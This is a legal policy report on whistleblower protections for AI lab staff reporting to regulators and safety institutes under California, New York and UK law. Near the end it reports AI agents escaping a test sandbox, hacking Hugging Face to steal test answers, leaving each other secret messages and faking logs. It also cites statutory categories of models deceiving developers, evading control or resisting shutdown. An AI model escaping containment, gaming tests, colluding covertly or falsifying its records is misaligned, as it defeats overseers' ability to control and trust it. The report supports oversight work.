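# Channels for AI lab staff to make protected disclosures to safety institutes and regulators

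## What lab staff asked for in 2024 and what the law then protected

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. At frontier AI companies, or labs, which build the most capable AI models, such a report might concern a dangerous ability found in testing or a safety policy that managers set aside to meet a launch date. The recipient may be a regulator, a public body that can legally investigate companies and enforce rules on them, or a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but usually has no enforcement powers. Safety institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lab staff campaigned publicly for this kind of protection in 2024, when they had only general employment law to rely on.

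Employees who test a model see its failed tests and know whether anyone skipped a step that company policy required, while outsiders see only the released model and what the company publishes. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. They add that the United States had mostly not required safety testing, outside audits or incident reports, so officials depended heavily on what companies chose to tell them.

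Confidentiality agreements and equity can both keep an employee quiet. The agreements are often broad enough to cover almost everything the employee knows. Lab staff receive part of their pay as shares or rights to shares, and a company that can cancel or freeze these has leverage over people long after they leave.

### How a protected disclosure works

Laws against retaliation let people seek a remedy after they are dismissed, demoted, deprived of pay or equity, or otherwise punished for making a report. They can sue or complain to a government agency, but these laws rarely stop a dismissal before it happens. Whether a claim succeeds depends on who reported, what they reported, to whom, and what remedy the law provides. If a statute does not cover the person, the subject of the report, or the recipient, it does not protect the report, however important it was.

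The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong if a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have believed the report. But somebody deciding whether to report has to answer the first three questions in advance, often without a lawyer, and doubt about any of them is a reason to stay silent.

### What the law covered in 2024

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, so the most important statute was *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024). According to an opinion from the California Courts, the legislature passed it in 1984 to cover reports to government agencies and widened it in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. New York's general law, section 740 of the New York Labor Law (*Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), is broader in several respects.

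| | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Current and former employees, and individual independent contractors |
| What | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach | A supervisor or a public body, normally after giving the employer a chance to correct the problem |
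| Remedy | Reinstatement, lost wages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | Reinstatement or front pay, lost wages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful violations |

The second row mattered most to AI staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a model that gives very effective help with making a biological weapon once its safeguards are slightly manipulated. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who tested it tells the government. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 does not protect that employee. New York's danger test, which requires no breach of law and no minimum number of deaths, would plausibly cover the report. But the danger must be specific, and much of what worries safety researchers is a forecast. Bullock and Arnold expect the same wording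 in a later federal bill to exclude fears of highly speculative harms.

New York also requires the employee to tell a supervisor first. This requirement does not apply if the danger is imminent and serious, if the employee reasonably expects a cover-up, or if the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception would probably matter most at a lab, where managers tend to see test results before anyone complains about them. The statute's definition of "public body" includes any federal agency and any office within one. On its face, that covers the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was called in 2024, but no foreign institute.

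California also had a wide list of recipients, but staff had little guidance about which one to contact. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, directs people to a hotline at the Attorney General's office, which passes each call to the appropriate authority. In 2024, however, no authority was responsible for overseeing frontier models.

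Trade secrets created another gap in protection. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a lab could easily argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from trade secret liability to people who disclose in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not protect the employee in the bioweapon example either.

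Congress had passed no general statute protecting private-sector staff who report wrongdoing. It had passed laws for particular industries, including railways and food, but not for AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Broad-Cavanagh points out in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* that the act did not cover staff at privately held companies such as OpenAI, or most safety concerns at any company. Some employees could still have sued under judge-made rules against dismissals that violate public policy, but the outcome of such cases is hard to predict.

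### OpenAI's exit agreements

These gaps became a public issue in May 2024 through a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the part they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, risked his equity by refusing to sign, and the terms became public soon afterwards.

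OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms, but the law that had allowed them did not change, and another lab could still have drafted the same clauses. A court might have refused to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people will risk their savings on that possibility.

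In July the dispute reached a regulator. A lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
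- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained the violations.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to inform past and present staff of their rights. According to Heise's *OpenAI*, a company spokeswoman responded that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This change addressed only part of the complaint. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

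The whistleblowers went to a financial regulator, the SEC, because it had a rule they could use. Companies may not impede people from contacting the SEC about possible securities violations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). No similar rule covered reports about dangerous models. The alleged consent requirement is the most serious issue here, since it would have applied to confidential test results sent to any federal body, including a safety institute. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received from staff since 2023, and whether it had allowed them.

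### The Right to Warn letter

Between the Vox report and the SEC complaint, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For California that was an accurate reading of section 1102.5. They called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

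1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators, and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
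3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public or any of those recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The second principle is the most practical of the four and the hardest to implement. "Verifiably" suggests that staff should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace a report to them. The signatories did not say how, and software solves only part of the problem, because if six people saw a test result, a report describing it could have come from any of the six. The choice of recipients makes sense because each can do something the others cannot. A board can halt a launch, a regulator can demand documents,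 and an expert body can judge whether a technical claim is sound. But in June 2024 the United States had no regulator for frontier models, and the letter named no organisation for the expert role. Britain and the United States had both set up safety institutes by then, but the signatories did not mention them, and it is unclear whether they had a government body in mind for that role.

Under the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but should stay free to take their concerns to the public until then. This went well beyond the law, since neither section 1102.5 nor section 740 protects a report to a newspaper. There are serious reasons for that limit. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure could let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring away their staff, and that publishing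 details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The signatories partly addressed these concerns by agreeing that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But they left open when a process has "failed". The letter sets no deadline and names nobody to decide, so after two months without a reply from the board, an employee and the company could disagree in good faith about whether the process had failed.

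All four principles are promises by companies. The signatories did not ask any legislature for a statute, which is hard to reconcile with their own argument that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that corporate governance can't be relied on to fix this. A company can rewrite its policies, and breaking a promise does not carry the penalties of breaking a statute. The first responses contained no commitments. TIME quoted an OpenAI spokeswoman agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", and got no comment from Google DeepMind.

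### Evidence from financial fraud

The case for protecting insiders relies on experience in finance. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in SEC awards to more than 444 whistleblowers since the programme began in 2012. Whistleblowers qualify for an award only if their information leads to a recovery of money, so each award came from a report that helped investigators. The total excludes reports that led to no recovery, and it does not indicate how many of the frauds would have been discovered anyway. The programme both pays and protects whistleblowers, so the effect of protection alone is hard to isolate.

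Fraud is also a favourable case because it is already illegal, so the reporter knows roughly what counts and the SEC knows what to do with the report. It usually leaves records that an investigator can check. A report that a model might help someone attack a power grid is a prediction, and in 2024 it might not have described any offence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a Senate hearing that September that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". The record of financial whistleblowing supports the claim that insiders know things regulators miss, but it is much weaker evidence that protection would work where there are no rules to enforce.

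### SB 1047

California nearly enacted both the rules and the protection. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two weeks after the Right to Warn letter, begins with three paragraphs from the letter. At that stage the bill protected only employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's requirements. Wiener agreed to expand the protections.

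The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went much further. Staff could report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. They could report a breach of the safety requirements, or an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable "critical harm", even if the employer had broken no law. The clause covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. It also forbade developers from using terms of employment to block reports. By contrast, section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies, which may not cover an agreement that an employee signs individually.

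Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal process, send the reporter monthly updates, and share each report at least quarterly with officers and directors whom it did not implicate. These duties are close to the part of the letter's second principle that concerns the board. Two state officials would have taken the place of the regulator in that principle, and no body would have matched its independent expert organisation.

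The danger test was stricter than New York's. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused in certain ways, or other harms of comparable gravity. Bullock and Arnold imagine a model capable of cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. An employee reporting it would have had to argue that this harm was comparably grave or identify a breach of the safety requirements. The civil penalty for retaliation, set by section 1102.5, was at most $10,000, which is small compared with equity worth millions.

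More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2024 in support of the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The message does not mention the reporting clause, which the veto also blocked. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while continuing to spur innovation.

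## California's SB 53: who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Any employee of a frontier AI company is still protected when reporting a breach of law, which can now include a breach of the safety duties in SB 53. A smaller group, which the statute calls covered employees, is also protected when reporting a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

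### How a broken safety policy became reportable

In 2024, an employee who saw managers skip a test required by company policy had usually not seen them break the law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, quotes a similar example from the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group observed that a company might not violate any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol.

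SB 53 turns the protocol into a legal duty by requiring a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. A company that doesn't follow its framework violates a California statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside the covered group.

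Two other duties have the same effect. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead the public about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers must also report every critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report an incident can disclose that failure, and in doing so can tell officials about the incident itself.

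The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a company must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

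Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. The list determines what companies must tell OES, but staff may report a breach of the framework or a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) concluded that staff, too, mostly have to wait for harm before they can report, which is a misreading.

The main weakness is that companies write their own frameworks. A vague promise, such as to "take test results into account", is very hard to break. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An internal policy that isn't in the framework has no legal force under SB 53.

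### Catastrophic risks that break no law

Covered employees have protection if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". New York's general law stops at the danger. California adds a minimum size and a list of causes. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

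- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Staff reports can concern a model that does not pass the 10^26 threshold if its developer has trained or begun training another model that does.

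As a covered employee, the tester in the bioweapon example could now report the danger. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. Practitioners may be overlooking this. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026) treats as protected a security analyst who finds attackers exploiting a model to launch automated attacks on critical infrastructure. If people are directing those attacks, the analyst would probably also need to identify a breach of law.

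The single-incident rule excludes serious harms that are spread across several incidents. A model that contributed to ten deaths in each of 20 unrelated incidents would have contributed to 200 deaths without posing a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. But the rule keeps the statute focused on disasters, and it saves the Attorney General from having to argue about whether scattered deaths share a cause. It also doesn't affect reports that a developer has violated its framework, which don't depend on the number of deaths.

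Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires reasonable cause, not proof, but her complaint has some merit. A researcher who finds that a model resists shutdown in tests has no accepted method for estimating how many deaths could result, and the company's lawyers can challenge any estimate.

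The statute also leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. It defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI suggests that a narrow reading could cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A broad reading could include everyone in information security, because the definition of a critical safety incident used here includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify.

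Two provisions support the broader reading. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, and developers must notify covered employees of their rights. A company that gives annual written notice must get an acknowledgement from each covered employee, which would later be useful evidence that the company regarded that person as covered. But a company can post a workplace notice instead, which would not show whom it regarded as covered.

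### A worked case

Suppose a large frontier developer has built a model to run chemical plants, and tests suggest that it might escape the plant operator's control. A safety researcher, a salesperson and a contractor hired to test the model each report this to the Attorney General. They all reasonably estimate that one escape would kill 40 people, seriously injure nobody else and cause less than $1 billion in damage. In a second version, they estimate 60 deaths. In a third, managers also skipped a containment test that the company's framework required before release.

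| | Safety researcher | Salesperson | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths, no breach | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| 60 deaths, no breach | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| 40 or 60 deaths, framework breached | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

If 40 deaths are expected and there is no breach, the danger is too small to count as a catastrophic risk and there is no violation to report. If 60 are expected, the danger is large enough, but only the researcher is a covered employee. Once the test is skipped, section 1102.5 also protects the salesperson, and would do so even if no deaths were expected. The contractor has no protection in any version, although someone hired to test the model may understand the danger best. LawAI notes that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an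 employee.

Serious injuries count too, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would exceed the threshold. The numbers in the table are the toll if the accident happens, not the expected toll. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 400 people gives an expected toll of 40, but the accident itself is far above the threshold. The legal question would be whether a one-in-ten chance is "material", which SB 53 does not define.

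In New York, all three could probably qualify in every version under the broader section 740, if they had met its rule about telling a supervisor first.

### Who can receive a report

Outside the company, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside it, they can tell a manager who has authority over them, or a fellow covered employee with the power to look into the problem or fix it. SB 53 does not protect reports to the press or the public, even in an emergency. Employees reporting a breach of law can choose from more recipients, because section 1102.5 protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency.

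Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The context suggests California's, since the statute lets covered employees use the state hotline and requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature. The US Attorney General would count as a "federal authority" anyway. The statute does not define that term, so it is unclear whether it includes members of Congress or CAISI.

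California also divides reports between two offices. Companies send incident reports and summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to OES, while staff reports of catastrophic risk go to the Attorney General. As a result, the salesperson in the worked case could report the skipped test to OES with protection, but the researcher would not be protected in reporting a catastrophic risk there if it broke no law. The July draft of the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General as well. Separating the two kinds of report makes it harder for either office to notice when a company's account conflicts with its staff's, although each office may pass reports to other state agencies.

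LawAI observes that OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. A covered employee can therefore make a protected report about a danger that breaks no law, even though neither office has clear authority to act on it.

LawAI's further criticism, that SB 53 places no duty of confidentiality on outside recipients, is slightly too strong. As the Assembly committee's September analysis explains, an older law requires the Attorney General, or any agency to which a hotline call is referred, to keep the caller's identity confidential, though only during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. But the Attorney General may send those reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Before doing so, the office must "strongly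 consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the list does not include the risk of exposing the person who made the report.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, so the channel has to let it reply to anonymous reporters. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This stops a middle manager from keeping a complaint from them and makes it difficult for directors to claim later that they didn't know about it.

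Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable can therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that nothing expressly forbids a company from trying to identify the reporter.

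### What happens after retaliation

Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue. They must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons. This matters because employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for reporting a problem.

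A court must also grant appropriate temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether an order is just, it must consider whether retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. According to LawAI, other parts of the Labor Code give similar help to any employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

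SB 53 also closes two gaps in section 1102.5 for covered employees. It forbids contracts that would prevent them from making a protected report, and its protection has no trade secret exception. The salesperson in the worked case is not a covered employee, so they still have to rely on section 1102.5.

The fines are hard to defend. A large frontier developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. If it then dismisses the employee who reported the breach, the penalty for the dismissal is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The main reply is that the employee's own lawsuit deters companies more, since they may have to pay damages and legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists both such suits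 and the civil penalties as costs of non-compliance. The damages could be large for a well-paid researcher, but the researcher has to bring the case.

The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention cancelling shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened. It also reads a clause about lost equity value as limiting what a whistleblower can recover. The clause more plausibly means that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion threshold, which is how the September committee analysis treats it. Cancelling someone's shares for making a report would still be retaliation in the ordinary sense.

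### How the draft narrowed

The bill was considerably broader in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the hearing on 16 July describes a draft that differed from the final law in several ways:

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a risk that breaks no law | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Outside firms working on catastrophic risk | Developers could not use contracts to stop them or their staff from reporting | No protection |
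| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Type of event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Carried out or assisted by the model | Carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty threshold broadened the law, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The San Francisco Public Press traced the new limits on reporting to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part. Other late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

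Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi argued that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and said the sponsors took the labs' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted to leave existing law unchanged. They argued that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so protection should depend on a clear standard such as illegality. LawAI is generally critical of the limits but accepts that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

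That last argument is a reasonable case for excluding the salesperson, but it counts against excluding outside testers, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour. The trade secret argument is also weaker than it looks, because SB 53 only protects disclosures to officials or people inside the company, not leaks to competitors or the press.

A narrower bill may have been easier to pass. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which had a broader reporting clause, and Anthropic supported SB 53 as amended. But he did not object to that clause in his veto message, and the expert group he appointed later recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Without a record of who asked for the September amendments, it is impossible to tell whether the bill needed them to pass.

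### The law in 2026

The law's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting.

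Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why this was arguable. Nobody had been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought it uncertain that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The research group METR later investigated and found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthened the case for deception.

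An OpenAI employee might have been able to report to the Attorney General that month even if the incident did not meet the OES threshold. Any employee could have reported a breach of OpenAI's framework, if there was one. A covered employee could also have reported a catastrophic risk if they had reasonable cause to believe that models able to escape in this way might cause a disaster. But the OES decision could make it harder for later employees to show reasonable cause to believe that a company's silence about such an incident was illegal, because a state official has said publicly that it need not be reported.

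Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

There is no official count of staff reports yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This information will be incomplete because it need not cover breaches reported by other employees under section 1102.5, or reports made only to a federal authority or inside a company. OES must publish similar annual figures on critical safety incidents from the same date.

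The statute also does not provide for a public list of the companies it covers. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, and xAI as a frontier developer below the revenue threshold. That count is probably out of date. Google and Anthropic easily exceed $500 million in revenue, so their status depends on whether they have begun a training run above 10^26 operations, a figure that SB 53 does not require them to publish. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Staff who work on training will often know whether their employer has passed the compute threshold, but staff in other roles, such as sales, may not.

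In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be among the choices facing California. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. Legislators may act sooner. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a proposed Assure Act that would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and bring back outside auditors.

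## Whether safety institutes can receive staff reports

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI specialise in AI and already test frontier models. An employee who has found something dangerous might therefore prefer to tell them rather than the California Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services, which handle information under SB 53 and do not specialise in AI. But governments set up the two institutes to cooperate with companies, and someone who reports to one may have little legal protection.

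### From company reports to staff reports

Britain founded its institute in November 2023. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute would rely on information shared voluntarily. The paper suggests one process for academics and the public to report harms from deployed systems, and another for companies to disclose information about their own systems. Neither process covers an employee who wants to report a concern about an unreleased model.

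Two proposals from 2024 named safety institutes as possible recipients, but both mainly concern reports that a company makes about itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments about training runs, safety tests, dangerous capabilities and near misses, and listed the British and American institutes among the recipients. Developers would also describe cases in which their risk procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". A whistleblower might report the same failures, but here the company writes the report, and managers who skipped a test would have little reason to mention it.

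*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) came closer to proposing a staff channel. It proposed that a US government coordinator collect evidence of AI capabilities that can serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software, and pass it to agencies that could respond. Most reports would come from five to ten companies, but employees and outside testers could also report. The coordinator would need legal means to protect them and a whistleblowing unit that specialised in AI, because AI experts do not normally staff the government's existing hotlines. Four hosts were suggested for the coordinator: the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the federal cybersecurity agency and an office in the Department of Energy. Staff could therefore have reported to a safety institute only if Congress had chosen it as the host.

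Campaigners have also sought protections that don't name a specific institute. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes banning company policies that stop staff from telling "the government" about significant risks, illegal conduct or broken public commitments. That wording would cover reports to CAISI, including reports of broken commitments that were not legally binding.

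### The UK institute and the list of prescribed persons

British law protects outside reports most dependably when they go to a "prescribed person", a body or official that the government has listed to receive reports on particular subjects. According to the UK government's *Whistleblowing* guidance, the worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest, falls within the recipient's listed subjects, and is substantially true. The report can concern a likely future danger to someone's health or safety, and the danger need not involve a breach of law or a minimum number of deaths. British law therefore covers a wider range of concerns than California law does.

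The institute's position is weaker. In April 2026, the list of prescribed persons in the UK government's *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) included neither the institute nor the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department the institute belongs to. More bodies joined the list on 2 June, including the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms (*Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026), and CIISA, an independent standards body for film, television, music and theatre (CIISA, 2026).

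Unless the June amendment also added the institute, a report to it counts as a disclosure to a third party, the category that includes newspapers. The law can still protect such a report if the worker reasonably believes it to be substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. One of these must also apply:

- The worker reasonably expects punishment for telling the employer or a prescribed person.
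- No prescribed person covers the subject, and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer would lead to the destruction or concealment of evidence.
- The worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
- The failure is exceptionally serious, which a tribunal would decide case by case.

A researcher who told a manager first and then wrote confidentially to the institute would have a good argument under the third condition. A tribunal would probably also see that disclosure as more reasonable than a leak to the press, but the researcher might get a ruling only after losing the job.

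The list also includes local councils that enforce health and safety law, for dangers to the public that arise from people's work, and members of the House of Commons, for every subject on the list. Oddly, on a plain reading, a London researcher who feared that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have firmer protection in telling the council than in telling the government's AI testers. A tribunal might read the council's entry more narrowly, and the council could do very little with the report in any case.

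Ministers could quickly add the institute to the list of prescribed persons. The Security Industry Authority's change took about a month from reaching Parliament to taking effect. The institute's lack of enforcement powers would not rule it out. According to the UK government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, bodies usually qualify because they have an authoritative or oversight relationship with their sector, often as regulators, but the list also includes the NSPCC, a children's charity. Once listed, the institute would have to publish how many disclosures it received each year and how many it decided to act on. If ministers listed the Secretary of State instead, this duty would not apply, because ministers are exempt.

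### CAISI, foreign institutes and California law

Whether Californian staff can make protected reports to a safety institute depends on what they are reporting. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab employees, reproduces the wording of both relevant statutes. Section 1102.5 protects reports of a breach of law to "a government or law enforcement agency". CAISI appears to qualify because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The section does not require the agency to have any power over the breach.

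SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to "a federal authority", a phrase it does not define. The phrase arguably includes CAISI, although CAISI has no enforcement powers and "authority" ordinarily means a body with official power over something. Where SB 53 requires companies to report imminent dangers, it refers to agencies "with jurisdiction". The clause on staff reports has no such limit, which suggests the legislature did not intend one there. The duty to construe SB 53 liberally also favours including CAISI.

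The broader reading is probably right, but an employee who relies on it takes a risk until a court decides the question. The doubt concerns reports of dangers that break no law, which most need an expert reader. An employee can avoid this risk by reporting to the Attorney General and suggesting that the office consult CAISI.

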